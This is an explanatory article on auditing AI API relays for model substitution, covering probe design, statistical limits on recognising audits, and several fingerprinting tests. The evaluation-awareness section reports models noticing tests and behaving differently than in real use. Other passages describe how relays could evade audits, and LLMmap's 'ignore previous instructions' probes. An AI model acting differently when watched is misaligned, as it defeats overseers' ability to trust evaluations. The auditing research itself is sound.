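The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, since a provider that did this well would look honest. An auditor could check for this by sending public test questions and new ones of similar difficulty to both the relay and the reference. If the relay matched the reference on the public questions but did much worse than the reference on the new ones, it might be recognising the public set. The auditor needs the reference's results on both sets because genuine models can also do better on public questions,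 whose answers they may have seen in training.

### When the model notices the test

A model can recognise a test without the provider's help. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the BrowseComp benchmark and decrypted its answers. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. Answers to public benchmarks also leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model may find them while searching.

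*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, describes an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

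A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. The 96% figure also doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 has the same thought during ordinary work, or that the model acted differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls a model *evaluation invariant* to the extent that it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test, so a model could be highly aware of tests and still be evaluation invariant.

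Researchers can look for awareness of a test inside a model as well as in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with published weights and found that all of them distinguish internally between evaluation and real use, in at least some of their layers. Anthropic used similar tools to look for awareness that affects behaviour. cheema recounts that an investigator examined readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that took more care in tests and one that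 took less could both score 43%.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compared how six models behaved in tests and in real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles and had to decide how to respond. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, although models might be expected to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

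Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. At least in these tasks, the model's view of what the test measured mattered more than knowing that it was a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two other studies with similar findings. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

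Newer models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. The results don't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures.

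Evaluation awareness matters less for identity checks than for safety checks. If the genuine model notices a probe and answers it unusually, the reference copy should do the same, so the comparison remains fair. A relay's own system prompt could distort the comparison by making the model more or less suspicious, but so could any other effect of that prompt on the answers. A safety check is meant to show how the model treats people who are not testing it, so comparing it with another copy that also notices the test does not help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

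## Why should test requests resemble ordinary ones?

A relay can treat a probe specially only if it can tell the probe from a customer's request. If the two look much alike, a relay that catches most of the probes will also flag many customer requests and have to pay for the genuine model to answer them. Ordinary requests are also useful when nobody is cheating, because they measure the service that customers get.

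### Why hiding from an audit costs money

A relay can't identify new test questions from a list of known probes, but *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that it reads each question as it arrives and may still recognise the type. For example, a request for a random colour and a later one for a random number are different questions of the same familiar type.

A relay could also train a cheap model to imitate the genuine one on known probes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AgentProv* against their own test, which gives a model an everyday task, such as scheduling a meeting, and records which of several equivalent tools it picks. They trained a small Qwen model on a larger one's choices in 48 task templates. The small model passed the test on those 48 templates but failed it on 12 new ones.

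A relay that can't tell test requests from ordinary ones can still avoid detection by serving the genuine model on a random share of all requests, but that share may have to be large. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, their test rejected the endpoint when 40% of the answers came from GPT-4o and first accepted it at 50%. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, it first accepted the endpoint at 40%. At a 50% share, the relay would lose half of the money it saves by substituting the cheaper model.

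The argument also assumes that a rational provider gains from cheating only if it cheats on a sizeable share of requests. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states this premise directly and assumes the share is at least 10%. This is reasonable for a relay that wants to cut its costs, but it doesn't cover someone who wants to tamper with one particular customer's answers, which might take only a few requests and save no money.

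### A limit on what any recogniser can do

Let P(x) be the probability that a probe is the request x, and U(x) the probability that a customer's request is x. The relay's recogniser, the program that picks out likely probes, flags x with probability r(x). Its hit rate h is the share of probes it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of customers' requests it flags. Then

h − f = Σ r(x) · [P(x) − U(x)] ≤ D

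where the sum runs over all possible requests. D is the *total variation distance* between probes and customers' requests. To calculate it, take every request that is more common among probes than among customers' requests, and add up the differences P(x) − U(x). A recogniser that flags exactly those requests achieves h − f = D. No recogniser can do better, because any other request it flags adds at least as much to f as to h.

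The distance D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no requests in common. If a request is equally likely to be a probe or a customer's, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + D)/2. At a distance of 0.10, that is 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

If the relay sends every flagged request to the genuine model and substitutes at a rate s on the rest, the overall substitution rate is s(1 − h) for audit requests and s(1 − f) for customer requests. These rates differ by s(h − f), which can't exceed sD.

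### An example with 200 probes

In this made-up example, an auditor sends 200 probes. The genuine model's answer differs from the recorded one on 5% of probes, and the substitute's differs on 50%. At a 5% significance level, an endpoint fails if it has 16 or more mismatches, which happens in 4.4% of audits of an honest endpoint. If the substitution rate during the audit is a, each probe has a 0.05 + 0.45a chance of a mismatch.

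The relay substitutes on 30% of the requests it doesn't flag. The table shows its results with no recogniser, with a good one, and with the best one possible at a distance of 0.10.

| Relay | Probes flagged (h) | Customers' requests flagged (f) | Substitution in the audit | Substitution for customers | Chance of failing the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recogniser | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% | Over 99.9% |
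| Probes are easy to recognise | 95% | 1% | 1.5% | 29.7% | 11% |
| Distance 0.10, relay tries to pass | 95% | At least 85% | 1.5% | At most 4.5% | 11% |
| Distance 0.10, relay tries to save money | At most 11% | 1% | At least 26.7% | 29.7% | Over 99.9% |

When the probes are easy to recognise, the relay cheats on almost 30% of its customers' requests and usually passes the check. When the distance between probes and ordinary requests is 0.10, the relay can flag 95% of the probes only if it also flags at least 85% of its customers' requests, which leaves it at most 15% of its savings. If it flags only 1% of customers' requests, it keeps nearly all of its savings but almost certainly fails.

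The limit also makes a pass evidence about how the relay treats its customers. This test catches substitution on 15% of the probes more than 95% of the time. At a distance of 0.10, a relay that cheats on more than 25% of its customers' requests must also cheat on more than 15% of the probes, so it would fail more than 95% of its audits. A relay could still cheat on 10% of customers' requests without the auditor ever receiving an answer from the substitute, if the auditor never sends requests of that kind.

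An auditor needs far more requests to catch a cheating provider if the provider can recognise most of them and answer those honestly. Guo and colleagues calculate that if a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check exposes 1% of the substituted answers, about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of catching it. They assume, without testing, that the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from other people's. If it recognised 95% of the audited requests and answered them honestly, the auditor would need about 60,000.

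An auditor can make partial recognition less useful to a relay by analysing each type of probe separately instead of counting mismatches across all of them. Miao and colleagues calculate a p-value for each of their five probes and combine them, giving the most weight to the smallest. If a relay recognises four of the probes, those four might have p-values around 0.5. But if the fifth has a p-value of 0.0001, the combined p-value is still about 0.0005, and the relay fails.

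### What ordinary requests show about an honest provider

The same limit applies when nobody is trying to recognise probes and the auditor just wants to know how often an endpoint's answers are wrong. The error rate on probes can differ from the error rate on customers' requests by at most the distance D. If 8% of the answers to probes are wrong and D is 0.10, the error rate on customers' requests is at most 18%. If D is close to 1, the auditor learns almost nothing about the error rate on customers' requests.

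Some relays passed LLMmap for Gemini 2.5 Flash but did badly on medical questions. LLMmap's fixed questions may have tested something that medical users don't rely on.

Short questions may also be a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Wu, Ying and colleagues measured how far seven routes to a DeepSeek model deviated from official behaviour in short probes and longer passages, then compared these measurements with benchmark scores. The measurements had little association with accuracy on graduate-level science questions. On the programming tasks of Terminal-Bench, the route with the largest occasional deviations passed 82.6% of the tasks that needed the least output from the model, but only 13.6% of those that needed the most. This is only a hint, because longer tasks are usually harder for any model, this route's gap to the comparison route did not grow steadily with length, and the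 team ran the probes and tasks at different times. Still, a customer who runs long programming jobs shouldn't rely on an audit of one-line questions.

Resemblance also helps with evaluation awareness, at least when the task itself makes a model suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if tests and real use contain the same tasks, a task that makes the model suspect a test will do so about as often in real use, so the test would still represent real use reasonably well. The study took tasks from AISI staff's own use of Claude Code to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. Ordinary tasks don't help if the files or tools around them look fake.

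Making probes resemble ordinary requests conflicts with the earlier advice to leave out hacking, biology and other sensitive subjects. Leaving them out prevents false accusations caused by safety classifiers, but makes the probes less representative. If 8% of customers' requests concern the excluded subjects, the distance is at least 0.08, and a relay could substitute another model on all of those requests without the auditor noticing. For a relay whose customers mostly do security work, the distance would be so large that a pass would mean little.

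### What else gives an auditor away

The distance between test requests and ordinary ones has to account for everything the relay can see, not just the words of a request. Fang and colleagues point out that a relay may route requests according to the user's account, the time or the current load.

Small differences also add up over many requests. Suppose that 55% of probes are shorter than 20 words, compared with 45% of customers' requests. The length of a single request is a weak clue to who sent it. But 200 requests from one account would include about 110 short ones if the sender is an auditor and about 90 if the sender is a customer. If the relay flags every account with more than 100 short requests, it will catch about 91% of auditors and wrongly flag about 7% of customers.

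In practice, the relay would do worse than this calculation suggests. The calculation treats a customer's requests as independent draws from the whole market, but one customer may send mostly short questions and another mostly long documents, which makes false alarms more common. The relay also has to answer the early requests before it has seen enough to judge the account, and an auditor can spread the probes out. Still, an auditor who checks only whether each question looks natural on its own may badly underestimate how recognisable the audit is.

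Anthropic already looks for patterns of this kind to catch distillation attacks. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis. The prompt may seem benign on its own, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company had built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems" to find such patterns. An audit is thousands of times smaller, so the same tools might not detect it, but a relay could use similar methods to look for auditors.

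### Which requests are ordinary?

People use the same model for very different things, so there is no single kind of ordinary request. Much of the traffic to an endpoint doesn't come directly from a person. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models can tell tests from real use, dropped a question from an earlier study because the question assumed that real requests always come from a human, and so would have misclassified requests from, say, a program that sorts email.

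Probes can perfectly imitate one kind of request and still be easy to separate from the relay's traffic as a whole. Suppose that 80% of a relay's traffic comes from coding agents and 20% from people chatting, and that the auditor sends only chat questions. The relay can serve the genuine model to everyone who chats and the substitute to every coding agent. This rule flags every probe but only 20% of customers' requests, so the relay keeps 80% of its savings. The relay doesn't need to know that an audit is taking place. To prevent this, the auditor would have to send coding requests too, in roughly the proportion that customers do.

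The choice of requests also affects how much a test can detect, even if the relay doesn't recognise it as a test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to detect a coarsely rounded copy of Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. Averaged over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%, the test's power was 14% with programming tasks, 30% with mathematics problems and 39% with prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with ChatGPT. The lowest figure, for programming, is the relevant one for a customer who uses the model to write code.

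Auditors rarely know what a relay's other customers send. A company auditing a relay for its own purposes has an easier job because it can model the probes on its own work. But if the relay treats all customers alike, these probes may represent the company's own service well and other customers' service badly.

### Has anyone measured the distance?

There seems to be no published study of how well a classifier can separate ordinary-looking probes from real customers' requests. Zhu and colleagues want their prompts to be "indistinguishable from ordinary user traffic", and taking them from real conversations is a sensible way to attempt this. But they did not measure how well a relay could detect the test, only how well the test detects substitutes, and they acknowledge that they did not try it against a provider that knew the method fully. Fang and colleagues showed that their test still works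 when they reword the questions or change the format. Testers can therefore avoid a fixed pattern more easily, but the result doesn't show how many of the reworded questions a relay would recognise.

Unnatural probes can be easy to detect. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a small language model could almost perfectly distinguish one set of computer-optimised probes, which look like gibberish, from real user prompts in the WildChat dataset.

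The closest evidence on natural-looking requests comes from EvalDetectBench, which measures whether a model can tell a test from real use after reading the whole exchange. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.50 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real exchange.

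An AUROC of A implies a distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). The distance between these evaluations and real exchanges was therefore at least about 0.31 based on the weakest models' scores, and at least about 0.53 based on the strongest models' scores. Both are far above the 0.10 in the worked example. But many of the evaluations were benchmark questions not written to look ordinary, and the models could read the answers as well as the requests, whereas a relay has to choose a model before there is an answer to read. The figures may therefore not apply well to a careful audit, but they suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume a small distance.

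A direct study would train a classifier on some of an auditor's probes and a sample of real requests, then measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate on new ones. A good classifier would prove that the distance between probes and real requests is large, but a bad one wouldn't prove that it is small, because a relay might build a better classifier or use information about accounts. The relay also sees its own customers' requests, while an outside researcher would probably have to use a public collection such as WildChat, which may look quite different.

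### Harms that ordinary requests rarely trigger

Making probes more ordinary also makes them less likely to reveal rare problems. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's silent safeguards affected 0.03% of requests. An auditor looking for a fault that rare would need to send about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would still have to notice that something was wrong with the answer. Ordinary challenges never exposed the backdoored GPT-2 in *Trust from afar*.

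Sometimes the cause of a rare harm also changes everyday answers slightly. Zhu and colleagues tested two small models with hidden system prompts that told them to ignore their safety rules. Their test used only WildChat prompts and detected these modified models with a power of 86% to 90%, again averaged over all substitution rates. It also detected models trained on harmful answers after a single pass through the training data. An auditor can therefore find some dangerous changes without sending a harmful request, but the test shows only that the answers have changed, not whether the change is dangerous.

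## Which kinds of probe look ordinary, and what does each reveal?

A harmless probe can still look unusual, and even one that looks ordinary on its own can stand out once an auditor has sent hundreds like it. The table compares seven kinds of probe that researchers have used.

| Kind of probe | Harmless example | What the auditor looks at | What the auditor needs | What could give it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
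| Fixed question bank | "Is climate change a pressing global issue?" | Which known model answers most similarly | Recorded answers from many models | Anyone can look up the questions |
| Identity question | "Who created you?" | The name in the answer | Nothing | The subject |
| Optimised suffix | A request for a random number, followed by a computed string | Whether a preset number comes back | The claimed model's weights | The string looks like gibberish |
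| Text continuation | "Continue this paragraph about a bank" | How the wording varies | A reference | Many copies of each prompt |
| Tool choice | "Schedule a meeting", with four calendar tools | How often the model picks each tool | A reference | Several tools for the same job |
| Random choice | "Pick a number from 1 to 100" | How often the model picks each number | A reference | A rare subject, repeated often |
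| Paired question | A quiz question, with and without a request for steps | How much longer the answer gets | A threshold set in advance | Two nearly identical requests |

### Harmless questions that look odd

LLMmap, the program that Zhang and colleagues used on shadow APIs, uses eight fixed questions. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (*LLMmap*, 2024) chose them from about 50 candidates by repeatedly adding the one that most improved accuracy. They wanted questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt.

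Four of the eight probes use plain language, including a true-or-false question about climate change and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Three are harmless but look like an attack, because they wrap a short question in stray brackets and tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. This wording makes the answer depend less on the system prompt. The remaining probe is a naturally worded but harmful question about how to build a bomb, included because models word their refusals differently.

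Pasquini and colleagues trained one version of LLMmap on all 42 models in their study, and it identified the right model about 95% of the time. Another version turns the answers into a numerical signature, so auditors can add new models to the library without retraining. That version was right only 81% of the time for models it had not seen in training. If an auditor failed every endpoint it misidentified, about 19% of honest endpoints would fail. With 24 honest endpoints, that would mean four or five failures on average, which is between the two earlier estimates for the shadow-API study.

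GateScope, a tool by Lin and colleagues, uses harder questions, including problems from a mathematics contest, graduate-level science questions, questions about events between 2021 and 2025, and geography puzzles that take several steps. The model has to return a list of reasoning steps and a final answer in a fixed, machine-readable format. GateScope then records features such as whether the answer is correct and the number and length of the steps, and a separate classifier for each model checks whether the features match that model.

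The fixed format reduces the effect of chance differences in wording, but a relay could detect every probe by looking for the shared template. The format also puts the reasoning in a separate field, which Anthropic lists as a common cause of refusals, so a genuine Claude model might refuse some of the questions. Fang and colleagues ran an adapted version on 12 honest endpoints and got no false alarms, but they did not test it under changed system prompts.

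Optimised suffixes look the least like normal requests. *TRAP* (2024) asks a model for a random number and adds a string tuned by computer for one particular model. That model then returns a three-digit number the auditor chose in advance, such as 314. Other models should still pick at random, so they would rarely give the same number. A harmless request therefore gives a very clear signal of whether the auditor is talking to the target model. But tuning the string requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't do it for a closed model such as Claude. A system prompt could also weaken the effect by changing the text the model reads with the string.

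### Why identity questions fail

People ask chatbots what they are, so "Who created you?" looks ordinary. That doesn't help the auditor, because a relay can make the model give everyone a false name without having to distinguish auditors from customers.

Honest models also get their own names wrong. Pasquini and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, named DeepMind, and that SOLAR, from the Korean company Upstage, claimed to be GPT-3. This usually happens because developers train models on text that other companies' models wrote. Only one of the 42 models tested gave its exact version correctly.

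A wrong name can still be useful if the auditor compares it with the reference's answer instead of the model's real name. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, gives its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gives Phi. LLMmap includes two identity questions for this reason. But an honest provider may tell its model to play a shop assistant with a different name, which would change the answer even though the provider hasn't swapped the model.

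### How Model Equality Testing compares two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) examines how a model's answers vary, not whether they are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin gave models the first 100 characters of each of 25 Wikipedia passages and asked them to continue the text. They collected about ten continuations of each passage from both the reference and the endpoint under test.

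Suppose a passage about a bank stops just before the bank's location. The reference continues it once with "London in 1972 and" and once with "London in 1975 with". The relay continues it once with "the City of London" and once with "the City in 1972". For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

The reference's two answers have the same word at two positions, and so do the relay's. No reference answer matches a relay answer at any position. The test's result, the matches within the two groups minus twice those between them, is therefore:

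2 + 2 − 2 × 0 = 4

If the relay were honest, the result should be about 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0.

Shuffling the answers between the groups shows whether chance could have produced a 4. There are only three ways to divide four answers into pairs. The original division gives 4 and the other two give −2, so the p-value is 1/3. Four answers are therefore too few to reject the relay at a 5% significance level, however different they look. With hundreds of answers there are far more ways to divide them, so a real difference can produce a very small p-value.

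With ten answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it later). Its power varied a lot with the kind of change. When the claimed model was Llama-3.1 8B and they compared answers character by character, the test always detected a switch to GPT-4o-mini. It detected a switch to the larger Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time, but to an 8-bit copy of the claimed model only 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected for an endpoint serving the unaltered model.

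Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. Some endpoints' outputs were further from those of Meta's published weights than a different model's would have been. Providers could also have caused such large differences by running the right model incorrectly.

A request to continue a paragraph is harmless, and a customer might send one. The published set of prompts is easier to spot because it uses the same instruction each time, with passages in five languages that can stop in the middle of a word. An auditor can use other prompts, because the calculation works for any text, but must still send each one repeatedly.

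### What a choice of tools reveals

Many programs let a model call *tools*, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email or adding a calendar event. AgentProv, the tool-choice test by Wang and colleagues, includes a scheduling task in which the model can choose from four tools with names such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". All four have the same description and any of them would work, but models differ in which they tend to choose.

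The auditor sends 20 such tasks 50 times each and shuffles the tools every time, so that a model's preference for the first item on a list does not distort the result. Answering without a tool and making a badly formed call each count as separate choices. For each task, the test compares how often the reference and the endpoint make each choice, squares the differences, and adds them up. If the reference picks one tool 60% of the time and another 40%, while the endpoint does the opposite, the sum is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The test then adds up the results for all 20 tasks, scales the total by a constant, and gets a p-value from a permutation test, as Model Equality Testing does.

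Wang and colleagues compared 36 small and medium-sized models with published weights, which gave 630 pairs of different models. AgentProv, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues each distinguished every pair, so this result doesn't favour any of the three.

The tests differed much more in how often they wrongly rejected genuine models. Wang and colleagues added a system message to five models, containing a single space, a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They then compared each model with itself without the added message, so every rejection was a false positive.

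| Test | False positives in 15 trials | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentProv | 1 | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test | 8 | 53% |
| Model Equality Testing | 10 | 67% |

With the single space alone, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models. A system prompt easily changes a model's wording but is less likely to change which calendar tool it picks.

The advantage over the other two tests is large, but 15 trials can't establish a 7% rate precisely. If the trials were independent, a test with a true false-positive rate of 25% would produce at most one false positive in 15 trials about 8% of the time. AgentProv did worse with a system prompt for software agents, wrongly rejecting two of six models. Model Equality Testing rejected four of the six, and Zhu and colleagues' test rejected all of them. An auditor who uses AgentProv on a relay that adds its own rules about tools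 should expect some false alarms.

AgentProv may also be less sensitive to some changes that matter. It accepted a 4-bit copy of one model but rejected a 4-bit copy of another, while the other two tests rejected both. Accepting the copy was a mistake only if the auditor counts such coarse rounding as substitution.

This makes the results from real providers hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. AgentProv accepted seven, Zhu and colleagues' test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Token counts suggested that five of the nine had added hidden text, usually a single token but 25 in one case. Nobody outside the providers knows what the endpoints were running, so the other two tests may have rejected some endpoints only because of this text, or AgentProv may have missed real changes to the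 models.

A request to schedule a meeting is ordinary, but few real programs offer four tools with identical descriptions for the same job. A relay could look for that redundancy even if it had never seen the task. Wang and colleagues showed that AgentProv still works with reworded descriptions or random tool names, which helps against a relay that uses a simple list of known probes. They also recommend keeping some tasks private, but neither step removes the redundant tools.

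### How a request for visible steps can expose a padded bill

A provider can run the advertised model and count its tokens correctly but still overcharge by secretly making the model write more. Checking the bill against the number of tokens would not reveal this, because the model did produce those tokens. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such padding with ordinary multiple-choice science questions.

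The auditor sends each question in two separate requests, once alone and once with a sentence asking the model to write out its reasoning step by step before the final answer. The added sentence should make a normal answer much longer, but it should have less effect if the provider is already padding its answers. Chen and colleagues found that each of five ways of padding made answers at least ten times longer on average, but strengthening the padding or adding a second method usually had much less effect.

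A question scores one point if asking for steps lengthens the answer by 60% or less, and two points if it doesn't lengthen the answer at all. For example, a question scores one point if its answer grows from 100 tokens to 150. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores, and flags the service if the total is at least three. Counting only the highest scores helps when a provider pads only some of its answers.

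This check needs no reference, and because a system prompt applies to both answers, much of its effect cancels out. In tests on four models with published weights, Chen and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 0.02% without a system prompt and less than 2% with either of two harmless ones. For one model instructed to be helpful, the rate was 7.3%. The test's power averaged 85% across padding rates from 0% to 100% of requests.

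To hide, a provider would have to stop padding its answer to the plain question, which looks like any other quiz question. It could easily recognise the request for steps, but if it stopped padding only those answers, they would get shorter and the difference would look even more suspicious. A provider could still link the two versions if the one with the request arrived first. Chen and colleagues suggest varying the order, timing and wording to make them harder to link.

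They flagged 7 of 15 commercial services that sold OpenAI models, six of them with the minimum score for a flag. All four services selling GPT-4o-mini scored zero, while seven of the ten selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models were flagged, which suggests that the model may explain some of the results. A newer model might set out its steps without being asked, or do most of its reasoning before the visible answer. Asking for steps would then add little even at an honest service. Auditors could check this by running the same questions on OpenAI's own endpoint.

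### Do requests for random numbers look ordinary?

Miao and colleagues ask models to pick from short lists, and the IRIS test uses requests for random numbers and strings. Models strongly favor certain answers when asked for random ones, so a few harmless questions can tell them apart. These patterns also depend on how a provider runs the model. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Bruckner in which 10 of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model differed more from each other than some different models did.

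Fang and colleagues judge that IRIS fails their requirement for benign and renewable probes, but they don't report testing how easily a relay could recognise IRIS's questions. One could object that a person might type "pick a number from 1 to 100" into a chat.

Both views are reasonable. A single request for a random number looks ordinary, but an audit may consist entirely of such requests, which customers rarely send. If one customer request in 1,000 asks for a random choice, a relay could send all of those requests to the genuine model, pass the audit and lose only 0.1% of its savings. The distance between probes and customers' requests, as used in the earlier limit on recognisers, would be 0.999. Mixing in unrelated questions would make the auditor's account look more normal, but the relay could still pick out each request for a random choice.

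Fang and colleagues' rating of Model Equality Testing raises the same issue. They judge its probes benign and renewable, which is fair for a single request, but they overlook the repeated requests.

Probes that cover many subjects are harder to recognise in this way. Pasquini and colleagues replaced LLMmap's eight questions with 30 drawn at random from a public collection of 52,000 instructions, such as "Is the number 12 prime?" and "Recommend a movie for me." After retraining, LLMmap named the right model about 90% of the time. Each ordinary question revealed less than one of the original eight, but the 30 together revealed almost as much as those eight.

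Pasquini and colleagues argue that a relay could not tell such questions from normal use if the auditor drew them evenly from everything honest users ask. They did not test this, and a relay could also download the public collection. Writing new questions avoids that problem, but LLMmap would need new answers from every model in its library. At the scale of the original training set, with 42 models in 75 configurations each, 30 new questions would require 94,500 answers. An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint runs one claimed model can avoid most of this work by comparing the endpoint with that model alone. Fang and colleagues do this with obscure facts, and Zhu and colleagues do it with everyday prompts.

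## How does a check made of ordinary factual questions work?

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), a method from Fang and colleagues, sends an endpoint a few hundred short factual questions and counts how many answers differ from those the claimed model gave earlier. One question asks for the boiling point of phosphorus oxychloride, which chemistry handbooks list as about 106 °C. The question is useful because the claimed model gives the same number every time, while many other models don't.

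### Why the facts must be obscure, but not too obscure

Common facts, such as the capital of France, don't distinguish one model from another. Fang and colleagues had four models propose common facts, such as the orbital periods of planets. For 69% to 74% of the usable facts, the claimed model and Qwen3.5-9B, a small and very cheap model, gave the same steady answer.

Extremely obscure facts would make an honest relay look like a cheating one, because the claimed model has no stored answer and guesses a different number each time. KBF therefore looks for facts at the edge of the claimed model's knowledge, where that model still gives the same number each time but other models give a different number or none.

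Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model can't infer the year a museum opened from other facts, so it has to store the year, and a small model has less room for such facts. Li tested 93 models with published weights on about 1,400 facts at seven levels of obscurity, and the number of parameters accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Such questions are therefore useful to an auditor who suspects that a relay has replaced a large model with a small one. They are less useful for telling apart two models of similar size, because those models have to have learned different facts.

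The recorded answer doesn't have to be correct. GPT-5.4 consistently answers that the distant object 2003 UZ413 has a semi-major axis (roughly, its average distance from the Sun) of 43.12 times the Earth's, while NASA's database lists about 39.4. KBF keeps the question anyway, and would count the correct figure from a relay as a mismatch. Errors like this are useful because a cheaper substitute sometimes gives the right answer where the claimed model gives a wrong one. They may also be quite specific to a model. Li found that the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer on rare facts can distinguish models that share weights from models retrained from scratch.

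### Finding the questions

The auditor starts by asking the reference to propose facts, each with a name and a number. Fang and colleagues used 15 subject areas, including chemistry, biology, astronomy, mathematics, programming and cryptography. In later rounds, the auditor lists the names already proposed and asks for more obscure ones. These requests are needed because models tend to write easy questions. When Li used GPT-5 to write questions at set levels of difficulty, about 82% fell in the two easiest levels regardless of the instructions. Asking for specialist topics gave Fang and colleagues 1.7 to 3.5 times as many usable questions as asking for common facts.

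Each candidate question then has to pass two filters. First, the reference answers it three times, once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7, and the answers must agree. Boiling points may differ by up to 3 °C and drug half-lives by up to 10%, but chromosome counts must match exactly. Second, Qwen3.5-9B answers the same question, and the auditor drops the question if this small model gives the same answer as the reference.

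Fang and colleagues showed that both filters matter by removing one at a time and simulating 100 audits of 200 questions from stored answers. With GPT-5.4 as the claimed model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the substitute, removing the check for steady answers reduced detection from 99 audits to 49. With Sonnet 4.6 as the claimed model and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the substitute, removing the small model's filter reduced detection from 95 audits to 38. The choice of small model can also affect detection. With Llama-3.1-8B as the filter, the audit failed in all ten attempts to detect GPT-5.4 substituted for Sonnet 4.6, although it detected every other substitution they tried.

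### From mismatches to a verdict

Suppose an auditor has 200 questions that passed the filters. One asks for the boiling point of phosphorus oxychloride. The recorded answer is 106 °C, so 104 °C counts as a match and 112 °C as a mismatch. The auditor asks the reference all 200 questions again, and 10 of its answers don't match the record.

That is a rate of 5%, but the genuine model's true rate could be higher, because the auditor may have caught it on a good day. KBF allows for this with the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound*. This is the mismatch rate p₀ at which a result as low as 10 would occur only 1% of the time:

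Σ C(200, i) · p₀^i · (1 − p₀)^(200 − i) = 0.01, summed from i = 0 to 10

Here C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 200. The solution is about 9.8%. With more questions, the bound would be closer to the measured rate.

The auditor now sends the 200 questions to the relay. The null hypothesis is that the relay's mismatch rate is no higher than p₀. If the relay has m mismatches, the p-value is the probability of at least that many at a rate of exactly p₀:

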